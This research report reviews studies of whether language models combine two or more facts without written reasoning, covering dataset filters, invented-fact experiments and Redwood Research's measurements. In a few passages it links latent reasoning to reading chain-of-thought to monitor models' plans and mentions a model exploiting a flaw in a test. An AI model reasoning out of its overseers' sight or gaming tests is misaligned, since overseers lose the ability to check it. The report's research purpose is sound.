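For the unfiltered version, Yang and colleagues dropped the co-occurrence search, the rules for particular combinations of relations, and the exclusion of guessable and unusable cases. Because they dropped all of these together, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to each.

Dropping the checks one at a time would help show how much each changes the estimate, but the order would matter because two checks can catch the same case. Suppose a model knows both facts for 1,000 questions and answers 240 correctly. For half of the questions, at least one document mentions both the head entity and the answer. The model answers 160 of those correctly and 80 of the others, and half of its correct answers in each group are guessable.

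| Checks applied | Correct | Cases left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 1,000 | 24.0% |
| Document search only | 80 | 500 | 16.0% |
| Guessable cases excluded only | 120 | 880 | 13.6% |
| Both | 40 | 460 | 8.7% |

Together, the two checks lower the score by 15.3 percentage points, to just over a third of its original value. The document search lowers it by 8 points if researchers apply it first, but by only 5 if they have already excluded the guessable cases. Averaged over the two orders, the document search accounts for about 6.5 points of the drop and the exclusion of guessable cases for about 8.8.

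Researchers could run this experiment on real questions without building a separate dataset for each check. They would give every model the two-hop queries, single-hop queries and ablated prompts from one large unfiltered set, then label each case with the checks it fails. If guessable and unusable cases are counted separately, there are four checks and 16 possible combinations, and researchers could calculate a score for each combination from the same model outputs.

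They would also need to control for popularity, as in any comparison of filtered and unfiltered questions.

### Countries and years

The mix of question types affects the overall score even more than the filters do. GPT-4o's latent composability on SOCRATES was 84.5 percent when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7 percent when it was a year. Its overall score was 7.6 percent, close to the score for years, because about 96 percent of the questions have a year as the bridge entity and 2 percent have a country.

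If we ignore the few questions with other kinds of bridge entity, and let w be the share of cases with a country as the bridge entity, the overall score is:

score = w × 84.5% + (1 − w) × 5.7%

With equal numbers of country and year cases, GPT-4o would score about 45 percent. The table shows other mixes.

| Share of country cases | GPT-4o's overall score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% |
| 2.3% (about the SOCRATES share) | 7.5% |
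| 10% | 13.6% |
| 25% | 25.4% |
| 50% | 45.1% |
| 75% | 64.8% |

If about 22 percent of the dataset were country cases, GPT-4o's overall score would triple, even with every filter still in place. Yang and colleagues therefore had to keep the mix of question types nearly constant when they measured the filters' effect.

The mix of bridge entities also matters when we compare SOCRATES with older datasets. About three quarters of the questions in Compositional Celebrities use a country as the bridge entity. If GPT-4o composed facts about each type of bridge entity as often as it does on SOCRATES, it would score about 65 percent on that mix without using any shortcuts. This figure isn't a prediction, because Compositional Celebrities asks for different facts about countries. But it shows that a much higher score on Compositional Celebrities than on SOCRATES would not by itself prove that a model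 was using shortcuts on the older dataset.

Neither 7.6 nor 45 percent is the true composition rate. If Yang and colleagues had kept all the year questions left after the document search instead of a sample, the overall score would have been closer to 6 percent. The separate scores for countries and years are more informative because they don't depend on how many questions of each type the researchers kept.

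The country score is less precise because it comes from at most 166 questions, and fewer once we leave out those with facts that GPT-4o didn't know. With 100 questions, the margin from sampling error alone would be about 7 percentage points on either side of 84.5 percent, which is still small compared with the gap of almost 79 points between countries and years.

These scores also suggest that the threefold difference came almost entirely from year questions. GPT-4o already scores 84.5 percent on country questions, so even a perfect score would be only 1.2 times as high. If the filters cut GPT-4o's overall score by a factor of three, it would have scored roughly 21 percent on year questions without them.

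Guessing could explain part of such a rise for questions about Olympic hosts, but hardly any of it for questions about Nobel laureates. The experiment described above should therefore report each check's effect separately for each question type.

### Why countries might be easier

Yang and colleagues speculate that this is because training text often combines facts about countries. For example, an article about a university might mention the capital of its country, which would give the model practice in going from a country to a fact about it. Text that goes from a person to their birth year and then to that year's Nobel laureate is probably much rarer.

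The experiments with invented facts make it more plausible. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding combined facts to the training text, and none helped with people who never appeared in such facts. If large models also need training text that combines facts, as this result and that of Zhang and colleagues suggest, facts about countries would have an advantage, because there are fewer than 200 countries and many different questions lead to each one.

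However, neither experiment compared countries with years, and the two types of question differ in other ways. Years are numbers, and a model may link facts to a number less strongly than to a name. The facts needed for the second hop also differ, and a model that passes the single-hop check may still recall a prize winner less reliably than a capital city.

Researchers could test the explanation on a model with public training data, such as OLMo. They could count how often the training text combines facts through each country or year, then check whether the model composes more often through those with higher counts. Comparing countries only with other countries, and years only with other years, would rule out general differences between names and numbers as an explanation.

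The difficulty with years may also be specific to the models of that period. In Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, many questions use a number to identify the year of an award, and Gemini 3 Pro did much better on that dataset than GPT-4o did on the year questions in SOCRATES.

### Comparing models that know different facts

A model's overall score also depends on which facts it knows. In this invented example, both models compose in 80 percent of country cases and 5 percent of year cases, but Model B knows more of the facts behind the year questions.

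| | Country cases known | Year cases known | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 100 | 900 | 125 of 1,000 | 12.5% |
| **Model B** | 100 | 3,900 | 275 of 4,000 | 6.9% |

Model B composes just as well and has more knowledge, but it scores much lower because its extra knowledge adds 3,000 cases of the harder type to its test.

Comparative latent composability avoids this by using only the cases that qualify for every model. If all 1,000 of Model A's cases also qualify for Model B, those cases form the shared set, and both models score 12.5 percent.

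The shared set shrinks as researchers add models. If each model had a 70 percent chance of qualifying on any question, independently of the others, five models would share about 1,200 of the 7,232 questions and ten would share about 200. Real models would share more, because they tend to get the same well-known facts right. But adding a single weak model can still remove many questions from the comparison, which can change the other models' scores.

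A comparative score therefore depends on which models are compared. It can show that one model composes more often than another on facts they both know, but not how often either does so on everything it knows, so researchers also need to report each model's score on all the facts it knows.

### The same questions with written reasoning

GPT-4o scored 92.8 percent on SOCRATES when it could write out its reasoning, compared with 7.6 percent without written steps. This difference helps rule out several other explanations for the low latent score.

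- **The model lacks the facts.** A model can't reliably reach the right answer by writing out facts that it doesn't have.
- **The model misunderstands the question.** If the templates were too awkward to follow, the model would usually fail with a chain of thought too.
- **The answer key is wrong.** A faulty or outdated answer would count against the model whether or not it wrote out its reasoning.

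Together, these problems could explain at most about 7 percent of the cases, unless the model sometimes reached the right answer by luck. Luck is harder to rule out when the model makes the same guess every time. For example, a model that always assumes an unfamiliar university is in the United States could pass the single-hop check and then make the same correct guess in its chain of thought. Such guesses are unlikely to matter much when the bridge entity is a year, because a model would rarely guess the exact year.

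The comparison doesn't rule out unstable recall. A model that writes "Nyenrode Business University was founded in 1946" can then recall the laureate for 1946 much as it would in a single-hop query. Without written steps, it has to recall both facts while processing the full question. Some of the 85-point difference may come from better recall, although in Calderon and colleagues' tests, thinking improved the recall of single facts by much less than 85 points.

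The filters affect the size of this difference, but not the main finding that GPT-4o usually failed to combine the two facts unless it wrote out the steps. Even if removing the filters tripled GPT-4o's latent score, it would be about 23 percent, still around 70 points below its score with a chain of thought. On country questions, however, GPT-4o scored 84.5 percent without writing out the steps, so an overall comparison greatly exaggerates how much it needed written reasoning for those questions.

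### Looking for composition inside the model

Yang and colleagues used their earlier dataset, TwoHopFact, to look for signs of each hop inside three Llama 2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) rather than to count correct answers.

To look for the first hop, they measured how strongly the model recalled the bridge entity. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", they took the model's internal state at the end of the song title and converted it into probabilities for the next token (a piece of text). The recall score is the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", or "the singer of" with "a plagiarist of", so that the description no longer fit him. If the model had worked out who the singer was, the original wording should give a higher recall score.

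For the second hop, they adjusted the internal state in the direction that most increased recall of Stevie Wonder. They then checked whether the model's output became more consistent with its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p₂ and p₁ are the output probabilities for the two-hop and single-hop prompts, their measure is:

consistency = −½ H(p₂, p₁) − ½ H(p₁, p₂)

H is the cross-entropy, which is high when one set of probabilities predicts the other badly. The table shows how often each sign appeared at the model layer where it was most common.

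| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, head entity replaced | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, relation replaced | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Evidence for the first hop became stronger as the models got larger, but evidence for the second hop did not. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap did not shrink as models got larger.

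For the 7B model, replacing the head entity produced both signs together in up to 46 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent by chance. But given their separate rates of 71 and 64 percent, the two signs would coincide in about 45 percent of cases even if they were unrelated, so the combined figure adds little evidence of composition beyond the separate results. It is also not a composition rate, because even a tiny change in the right direction counts as a success.

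Measuring consistency has an advantage over checking answers because it doesn't count missing knowledge of the second fact as failed composition. A model that has the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother can still show the second hop by giving the same wrong name for both prompts. The method doesn't solve the problem for the first fact, because a model that has never learned who sang "Superstition" will show no reliable increase in recall.

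TwoHopFact has no filter for shortcuts either. Yang and colleagues looked for two signs that a model was following the two-hop path, even if something else mainly determined its answer, so a model could show both signs and still get its answer from a shortcut.

The results also varied widely between question types. With the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types showed strong evidence of both hops when the researchers replaced the head entity. One type, about a country's national anthem, showed strong evidence in every model, whichever part of the description they replaced. The bridge entity in those questions is a country, which fits the SOCRATES results, but TwoHopFact has no questions with years as bridge entities for comparison.

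### Comparing the datasets

Headline results from different datasets are hard to compare, even when they seem to measure the same thing. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed that newer models, including some from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, also have a compositionality gap. It defines the gap as the proportion of examples in which a model gets both hops right but the combination wrong. Taken literally, this definition divides the failures by all examples, whereas Press and colleagues divide them by the examples with both hops known. In the first invented example, 450 such failures would be a gap of 45 percent of all 1,000 questions but 75 percent of the 600 known cases.

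The four main datasets of real-world facts differ even more. Biran and colleagues designed theirs to study where composition fails inside a model, so their main result is about repairing failures by copying internal states back to earlier layers.

| Dataset | Size | Checks applied | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional Celebrities | 8,693 questions | Both single hops; combinations chosen to seem unlikely in training text, but no corpus search | Larger GPT-3 models knew more facts but did not have a smaller compositionality gap |
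| TwoHopFact | 45,595 pairs of prompts | Head and bridge entities must differ; no check for correct single-hop answers or shortcuts | Signs of both hops in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance |
| Biran and colleagues' dataset | 82,020 queries before filtering | Two ablated prompts; both single hops for failures, but only the first for successes | Copying internal states back could correct 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model and position |
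| SOCRATES | 7,232 questions | Both single hops; document search; rules for names and relations; guessable and unusable cases excluded | GPT-4o composed in 7.6% of cases overall, 84.5% with countries and 5.7% with years |

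## Do invented facts give a cleaner test?

Filtering natural facts always leaves some doubt about whether a model has already seen the combined fact, because most developers don't say what text they used for training. Researchers can avoid this by inventing facts. They train a model on the new facts, check that it recalls each one, and then ask a question that combines two of them. For example, if they invent the facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, and train the model on each separately, its training text can't have included the fact that Russ's spouse was born in Showing.

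Invented facts also remove most differences in popularity. The researchers decide how often the model sees each fact, so one fact can't be better known than another just because more web pages mention it.

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used facts like these to test whether language models can combine two things they learned separately. They later revised the paper and renamed it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, because a new experiment changed their conclusion.

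### Two facts learned separately

Balesni and colleagues wrote 693 chains, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. They used single words such as "Russ", "Hay" and "Showing" as names so that each name would be one token for Llama 3.

The researchers then split the chains into two groups. For 450 chains, the training data included both single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written reasoning and once without. They included these examples to encourage the models to learn a general way of combining facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test.

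The first group had four question-answer pairs per chain and the second had two, for a total of 2,286 pairs. The researchers wrote each pair in 30 ways, which gave 68,580 training examples.

They trained four models on this data: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. After training, the models answered the single-hop questions almost perfectly. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning, although GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini. Without written reasoning, all four did no better than chance.

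The single-hop check reused questions from the training data, so a model could have passed it by memorizing their wording. The results with written reasoning are better evidence that the models knew the facts, because the models had to use those facts to answer questions they had never seen.

### Measuring chance

Llama and Qwen could choose only from the answers in the test set. If all 243 cities are different, a random guess is right about 0.4 percent of the time. A model that guessed on every question would get about one right and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting ten or more right, so even a low score could be strong evidence of composition.

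Accuracy can still miss a small improvement, because it counts only the model's first choice. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which depends on the probability q that the model gives to the right answer aᵢ for each question xᵢ:

loss = −(1/n) Σ log q(aᵢ | xᵢ)

If training made the right city twice as probable but the model still ranked a wrong one higher, accuracy would stay the same. The loss would fall by log 2, or about 0.69.

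To find the loss expected by chance, the researchers shuffled the answers so that each question had an answer from elsewhere in the test set. Shuffling keeps the same mix of cities, so a model that had only learned which cities are likely answers would do equally well on the real and shuffled answers. The shuffled answers therefore control for this kind of guessing, as does a prompt with the head entity ablated.

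For Llama and Qwen, the two losses stayed almost equal throughout training. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for the GPT models, because they had no way to get the probability of an arbitrary answer.

### Attempts to make the models combine the facts

Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama without the examples of written reasoning, and then without any two-hop examples. Its latent accuracy stayed at chance both times, so the 450 worked examples had not helped it answer new questions without written steps.

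The researchers next tried to control where the model stored the facts. A language model processes text through a fixed sequence of layers. To answer a two-hop question in a single pass, it has to find the bridge entity early enough for later layers to look up the second fact. So they forced the model to store the first facts in earlier layers than the second facts, but it still failed to combine them.

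They also added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity internally. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. However, the objective did not reward the model for using the bridge entity to find the answer.

### Facts that share a document

The results changed when Balesni and colleagues put the two facts in the same training document or prompt, or replaced the second invented fact with a natural one. The table shows how well Llama 3 8B Instruct did in these cases without written reasoning.

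| How the model got the facts | Two-hop result |
|---|---|
| Two invented facts in separate documents | 0% accuracy, with loss at chance |
| Two invented facts in the same document | Accuracy above chance |
| Same document, with facts about three other couples | Lower accuracy, but still above chance |
| Same document, with facts about ten other couples | Accuracy at chance, but loss better than chance |
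| Two invented facts in the prompt, with ten decoy chains | Accuracy above chance |
| Invented first fact learned in training, natural second fact | About 20% accuracy |

When the two facts share a training document, the model can again use the subject-object shortcut. If "Showing" always appears after "Russ", the model can learn to link the two names without using Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, in which the head entity directly predicts the answer.

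Adding other couples to the document makes this shortcut less useful but doesn't remove it. With ten other couples, a model that had learned only which cities appeared in Russ's document could narrow 243 cities down to 11. If it guessed evenly among those, its loss would be log 11 (about 2.4), compared with log 243 (about 5.5) for a guess among all the cities. A loss better than chance is therefore weak evidence of composition here. A fairer baseline would be a random guess among the cities in the same document.

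### One invented fact and one natural fact

For the new experiment in the revised paper, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B Instruct only the first of the two facts. One invented fact is that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model may already know from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala, so the researchers could ask it who created Nadia's favourite language.

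The experiment used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts and 63 kinds of two-hop question. The model recalled more than 99 percent of the invented facts and about 65 percent of the natural ones. Without written reasoning, it answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, and its loss was well below the shuffled baseline.

If the model could compose only when it knew the natural fact, it combined the two facts correctly in roughly 20/65, or 31 percent, of the cases where it knew both. It therefore failed in about 69 percent of those cases, which is its compositionality gap. These figures are rough because the 20 and 65 percent are averages over many kinds of question.

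The successes are good evidence of composition, because no earlier text could have linked an invented person to a real programmer. Balesni and colleagues' claim that shortcuts can't explain a score above chance may be too strong for some of the questions. They give Finland as an example of a country of birth, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model might guess Nadia's country from her name. Shuffling the answers wouldn't reveal this, because the clue is specific to one person. A name seems much less likely to reveal someone's favourite programming language.

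### From a "two-hop curse" to a more limited claim

In the first version of the paper, Balesni and colleagues called the models' complete failure the "Two-Hop Curse". They suggested it might be a fundamental limitation, similar to the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" doesn't learn that "B is A".

They also pointed to results on natural facts. On questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, Llama 3.1 405B answered no questions correctly without written reasoning in about half of the question categories, even though the researchers counted only cases where it had learned both facts. But a score of zero is weak evidence if a category has few questions. A model that composes facts correctly 10 percent of the time would still miss every question in about 35 percent of ten-question categories.

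The researchers later added a notice that new research had contradicted their interpretation and advised readers to wait for a revised version. In that version, they kept the result for two invented facts but concluded that models can combine separately learned facts if one of them comes from the original training.

The change matters because they had connected the first result to AI safety. If models couldn't combine facts without writing out the steps, people could monitor the models' plans by reading their reasoning. The results with mixed facts show that at least one model, Llama 3 8B, can sometimes combine facts without writing out the steps.

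Zhang, Li and Wu's earlier study of co-occurrence also tested two-hop questions that combine two invented facts. Llama 3 8B answered 38.8 percent of them correctly after training on direct statements of the facts. The experiment used only 20 pairs of facts, so guessing may have helped more, and the training conditions were different. But the result is another reason not to treat zero as the normal score for invented facts.

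### Why a natural fact might help

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the models fail because they represent the bridge entity in two incompatible ways. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, "Hay" is the output. When it learns where Hay was born, "Hay" is the input. To answer without writing the name, the model must turn the first representation into the second. When it reasons in writing, it writes "Hay" and can then read it as input.

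Balesni and colleagues point out that even if models store invented facts differently from those they learn in their original training, this doesn't explain why a model can combine one of each. They leave explaining the difference between the two experiments to later research.

The experiments differed in other ways. The mixed one used only about 20 invented facts at a time, with realistic names instead of single words, and trained the model for 20 passes over the data instead of one. Preliminary tests suggested that the learning rate, the number of passes and the use of paraphrases didn't explain the results, but the number of facts and the style of the names could have affected them.

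### Training a model from scratch

Researchers can control all of a model's training data by training it from scratch on artificial facts. In *Grokked Transformers Are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), Boshi Wang and colleagues found that a small model could learn to combine such facts after very long training. The model first memorized its training questions and began to answer new ones correctly only much later, a delay called grokking. However, Balesni and colleagues note in their summary of this work that the ability didn't extend to questions unlike those in training.

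In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang and colleagues used a similar design to find out which questions such a model can answer. They created 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random links to other entities, for a total of 40,000 facts. They trained the model on each fact individually, but set aside 5 percent of the facts and built the two-hop training questions from only the other 38,000.

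This gave 273,600 training questions, or about 7.2 for each of the 38,000 facts, so nearly all the facts should have served as the second hop of at least one question. The researchers then tested the model on new questions covering every combination of facts that had and hadn't appeared in two-hop training.

| Facts used in two-hop training | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100% | 100% |
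| Second only | Improved late in training | 97% |
| First only | Near chance | 97% |
| Neither | Near chance | 84% |

The bottom two rows show the ordinary model failing, as described earlier, on questions whose second fact was never used as a second hop in training.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the model's earlier layers find the bridge entity, and its later layers must use it to look up the second fact. But when the model learns a fact in isolation, its earlier layers already find the answer, so the later layers learn only to pass that answer on, not to look the fact up.

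To test this explanation, they trained the later layers further on the facts they had set aside, supplying those facts as internal states instead of words. The model then did much better on the questions it had been failing, although the extra training included no two-hop questions.

They also built the looped model shown in the last column of the table. It passes its internal state through the same layers twice, so it can use what it learned about single facts at either step. Both models trained on the same facts, so the looped model's success suggests that the ordinary model failed because of how it had stored them. The looped model also did well on natural-language questions built from Wikidata, scoring 79 percent when only the first fact had appeared in two-hop training and 66 percent when neither had.

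### Testing the same explanation in a large model

Zhang and colleagues' findings could explain both of Balesni and colleagues' main results. In the first experiment, the model learned Hay's birthplace only as a single fact, so its later layers may never have learned to look it up. In the mixed experiment, the second fact, which links Scala to its creator, was natural. It may have appeared in many contexts in the model's original training text, including as the second step of a longer chain.

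This is only a possible explanation, because Zhang and colleagues used an 8-layer model and artificial facts. Balesni and colleagues also trained their models on far fewer two-hop questions per fact, with 0.5 in the 450 demonstrated chains compared with 7.2 in the symbolic experiment. They list this fixed ratio as a limitation because it may have been too low to make the models learn a general method.

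Researchers could test the explanation by training a model on a different two-hop question that uses Hay's birthplace. They might teach the model that Hay is also Kim's boss and train it to answer where Kim's boss was born. They would then ask where Russ's spouse was born. The model would have practised using Hay's birthplace as a second hop, but it would never have seen Russ and Showing together.

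If the model succeeded, it probably failed earlier because it lacked practice with that fact. If it still failed, the researchers would need another explanation, such as the number of facts or the way fine-tuning stores them. Either result would be more informative than the original failure, which doesn't show whether the model lacks a general ability to combine facts or just can't use these particular ones.

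### Putting the facts in the prompt

Another way to rule out missing knowledge is to put the facts in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues think this may also be closer to some situations that matter for AI safety. For example, a model working out how to exploit a flaw in a test might have most of the relevant facts in its context.

Redwood Research tried this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For each hop, it gave the model a table of every possible fact. If a question needed the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics for a particular year, for instance, the model could look up the name in the table. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables several times, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones.

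The tables contained real facts, so Opus 4.5 could also have used its memory. But none of the models Redwood Research tested did much better than chance on four-hop questions from memory alone, so the tables must have accounted for most of the improvement. With the tables, Opus 4.5 could use the result of one lookup as the input to the next, so its errors without them can't be due only to an inability to chain lookups.

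The test doesn't show that the model can combine facts from memory. Each hop only requires it to match a string in the prompt, so it never has to use an internal representation of the bridge entity to look up the second fact in memory.

### When facts in the prompt are not enough

Models sometimes fail to combine facts given in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models a very short two-hop problem with invented names and random years. Three sentences give the birth years of three people. Three more each pair a new person with one of the first three who was born in the same year, without giving the year. The problem ends with a question about the birth year of one of the new people.

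A model that picks one of the three years at random is right 33.3 percent of the time. Allen-Zhu trained models with up to 8 billion parameters from scratch, each on a trillion tokens of filtered web text, and then tested them. They included Transformers, the usual design for language models, and three families of linear models, which need less computation. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did clearly better than guessing, at about 50 percent.

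The formula for guessing used earlier gives a rough composition rate, c:

c = (50% − 33.3%) / (1 − 33.3%) ≈ 25%

So a score of 50 percent could mean the model followed the link in only about a quarter of cases. Most of the advantage over guessing disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text between the sentences.

In a simpler test, five sentences stated five people's birth years and the question asked for one of those years. Every model scored at least 99.1 percent when the prompt contained no unrelated text, so the models could read a year from the prompt. But this test checked only the second hop, because it didn't ask them to identify the person with the same birth year. Some of the errors on the two-hop questions might come from misreading the sentence that links the two people.

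Changing the question's wording or using facts such as cities and colleges instead of years made little difference. Allen-Zhu concludes that models learn even this simple skill slowly from ordinary web text, and recommends adding examples of multi-hop reasoning early in training.

These results are much worse than those for Opus 4.5 or the recent models in *ImplicitHop*, but Allen-Zhu tested models straight after their initial training, before any of the further training that developers use to improve reasoning and question answering. Llama 3 8B Instruct is the same size as Allen-Zhu's largest models, but it had gone through this further training and scored above chance in Balesni and colleagues' prompt test. A model's score on facts in the prompt may therefore depend as much on its training as on its size or design.

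### Teaching facts or using known ones

Researchers who train a model to reason in a new way must decide whether to teach it the facts too. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches, using two versions of a two-hop dataset. In the Full Knowledge version, the fine-tuning data contains the facts the questions require. In the Parametric Knowledge version, they keep only examples that match what the model already knows.

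The first version tests whether a training method helps a model both learn facts and combine them, while the second mainly tests whether it helps a model use knowledge it already has. The facts in the Full Knowledge version don't have to be invented, so the model may already know some of them. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of composition than in Balesni and colleagues' experiments.

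Amos and colleagues trained the same Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in five ways:

| Training method | Full Knowledge | Parametric Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| Direct answer | 33.5% | 31.9% |
| iCoT | 28.8% | 36.3% |
| Coconut | 33.7% | 32.6% |
| Thinking States | 54.9% | 43.1% |

In iCoT, the model starts by writing out its reasoning steps, and training gradually removes them. Coconut replaces the written steps with internal states that the model feeds back into itself. Amos and colleagues' method, Thinking States, generates short thoughts in words while the model is still reading the question.

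Thinking States did as well as a chain of thought on both versions. But because it produces intermediate steps in words, its scores don't measure latent reasoning as this report uses the term. Those steps can include the bridge entity's name before the model answers, even though they don't appear in the final answer or make the prompt longer.

The model scored about 21 percentage points higher with a chain of thought than with a direct answer on the Full Knowledge version, and 11 points higher on the Parametric Knowledge version. We can't take either difference as the amount of failed composition, because the model still got about half the questions wrong when it wrote out its reasoning. On the Full Knowledge version, it may not have learned all the facts from the training data. On the Parametric Knowledge version, it may have forgotten some facts during fine-tuning, as Kaplan and colleagues'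 model did.

The choice of facts also changed the ranking of the methods. iCoT scored almost 5 points lower than direct-answer training on the Full Knowledge version, but more than 4 points higher on the Parametric Knowledge version. If Amos and colleagues had used only one version, their conclusion about whether iCoT helps with two-hop questions would have depended on which one they chose.

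## How often do recent models combine facts without written reasoning?

Even the best 2024 model that Yang and colleagues tested on SOCRATES combined facts without writing out the steps in fewer than 10 percent of cases. In January 2026, Redwood Research reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had correctly answered 60 percent of the two-hop questions in a newer dataset. Such a score is evidence of latent reasoning only if the model wrote no steps. Researchers have several ways to ensure this, but each can fail.

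### Keeping written reasoning out

Chat models tend to write out their reasoning. When asked who hosted the Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year, a model may first write that she was born in 1984. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues put a blank at the end of each SOCRATES query and tell the model to "write down only what goes in the blank". Of the several instructions they tried by hand, this one suppressed written reasoning most effectively.

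Models sometimes ignore the instruction to answer without written reasoning. When asked for the national anthem of the country where an Indian college is based, one model wrote that the correct answer was India and then named India's anthem.

Yang and colleagues exclude a response as unusable if their program finds any accepted name of the bridge entity before the first accepted name of the answer. The bridge entity may appear after the answer, because by then the model has already answered. For example, they count it as a success when a model names Linus Pauling as the chemistry laureate of the year the composer Ryan Cayabyab was born, then adds that Cayabyab was born in 1954.

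In the other unusable cases, the model lists several candidate answers. One model, asked for the anthem of Woodie Flowers's country of birth, wrote a numbered list of three anthems. Yang and colleagues saw such lists most often in Qwen 2 models without instruction training, possibly because those models were trained on many multiple-choice questions.

The search for the bridge entity can miss a written step that doesn't use an accepted name. For example, it would miss "the year after 1983" when the bridge entity is 1984. The program also checks only correct answers, so a wrong answer counts as a latent failure even if the model named the bridge entity. This probably has little effect, because models that write out the bridge entity usually answer correctly.

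Redwood Research uses a stricter rule, marking a response wrong if anything comes before the answer, apart from stock openings such as "answer:". This prevents written reasoning, but it could also fail a model that wrote "the American scientist Linus Pauling" instead of just the name.

For Gemini, Redwood Research also limited the output to 20 tokens. This limit prevents long explanations, but a model could still write an intermediate fact before its answer, as in "1984, United States", so researchers also need a rule about what comes first in the output.

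### Reasoning outside the visible answer

Many recent models write a chain of thought before their visible reply, and the company that runs the model may hide it from users. If it's hidden, researchers can't tell from the reply alone whether the model reasoned in writing. They can switch this reasoning off in some models, but not in Gemini 3 Pro.

Redwood Research therefore prefilled Gemini's responses, writing the beginning of each one and letting the model continue. It also put 20 worked examples in the prompt, because these made Gemini much less likely to reason first. It marked a response as wrong if the service returned any reasoning with it.

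Prefilling can make a score too low, because the model may not be used to continuing a reply that someone else started. It can also make the score too high if the model reasons anyway and the service doesn't return the reasoning. Redwood Research estimates a slightly less than 10 percent chance that it significantly overestimated Gemini's performance for such a reason.

The four-hop questions are good evidence against hidden reasoning. With written reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered more than 95 percent of the questions correctly at every length. If Gemini had used hidden reasoning about as well in a fifth of cases, it should have answered roughly a fifth of the four-hop questions correctly, but its accuracy was at or near chance. The 20-token limit could have made hidden reasoning less useful, but a much higher limit made little difference to the scores.

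Some services also report how many reasoning tokens a model used. If the count is accurate, zero rules out a hidden chain of thought. It doesn't show how much computation the model did before its first word, and a model with more layers can do more of that computation without using any reasoning tokens.

### Telling a model to think silently

Yang and colleagues also tested whether telling a model to reason without writing would help. They instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step "only internally" and added a hint to find the bridge entity and use it, for instance by asking for the person's birth year. Its latent composability was 6.1 percent with this prompt, compared with 8.4 percent under the usual instruction.

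The hint specified which fact to look for first, so misunderstanding the question probably didn't cause the model's failures. Yang and colleagues think written reasoning helps because it produces the bridge entity early and clearly enough for the model to recall the second fact.

The errors that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made with written reasoning fit this explanation. 96 percent of them came from writing the wrong bridge entity, even though the model had given the correct one in the single-hop query. Most of these errors therefore look like unstable recall of the first fact rather than a failure to use it.

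### Redwood Research's dataset

Redwood Research generates its questions from templates. Each question usually starts with a fact whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, a person's age at death or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. The next template uses that number to identify one of the following:

- the element with that atomic number
- the US state that joined the union in that position
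- the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number

Another template can add a hop to the state's motto, flower or number of counties, or to the award winner's year or day of birth. For example, one two-hop question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Asking for the day of the month on which that person was born adds a third hop.

The templates have so many possible answers that always guessing the most likely one would be right less than 5 percent of the time, for both final and intermediate answers. Redwood Research also tried to avoid descriptions that work almost like names. For example, a model may treat "17th US president" as another name for Andrew Johnson because the phrase so often introduces him, which would leave only one real hop.

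Redwood Research combined largely unrelated facts to make shortcuts difficult. This protects against shortcuts less well than the document search used for SOCRATES, although few documents are likely to discuss both rubidium and a literature prize, for example.

The table shows the scores without written reasoning. "Filler" means that the numbers 1 to 300 followed the question. The last column is the square of the two-hop score, as explained below.

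| Model and prompt | Two hops | Three hops | Two-hop score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler | 60% | 34% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% | 21% |
| Opus 4, filler | 31% | 7% | 10% |
| Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

Guessing can't explain much of Gemini's score on two-hop questions with filler. Even with a guess rate of 5 percent, the earlier guessing formula gives a composition rate of about 58 percent. But GPT-4's three-hop score is low enough that guessing could explain all of it, and Opus 4's is only slightly higher.

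A two-hop question requires the model to use the result of one step as the input to the next, and a three-hop question requires it to do so twice. If the model succeeded equally often each time, its three-hop score would be the square of its two-hop score. Gemini's three-hop scores are close to this value with and without filler.

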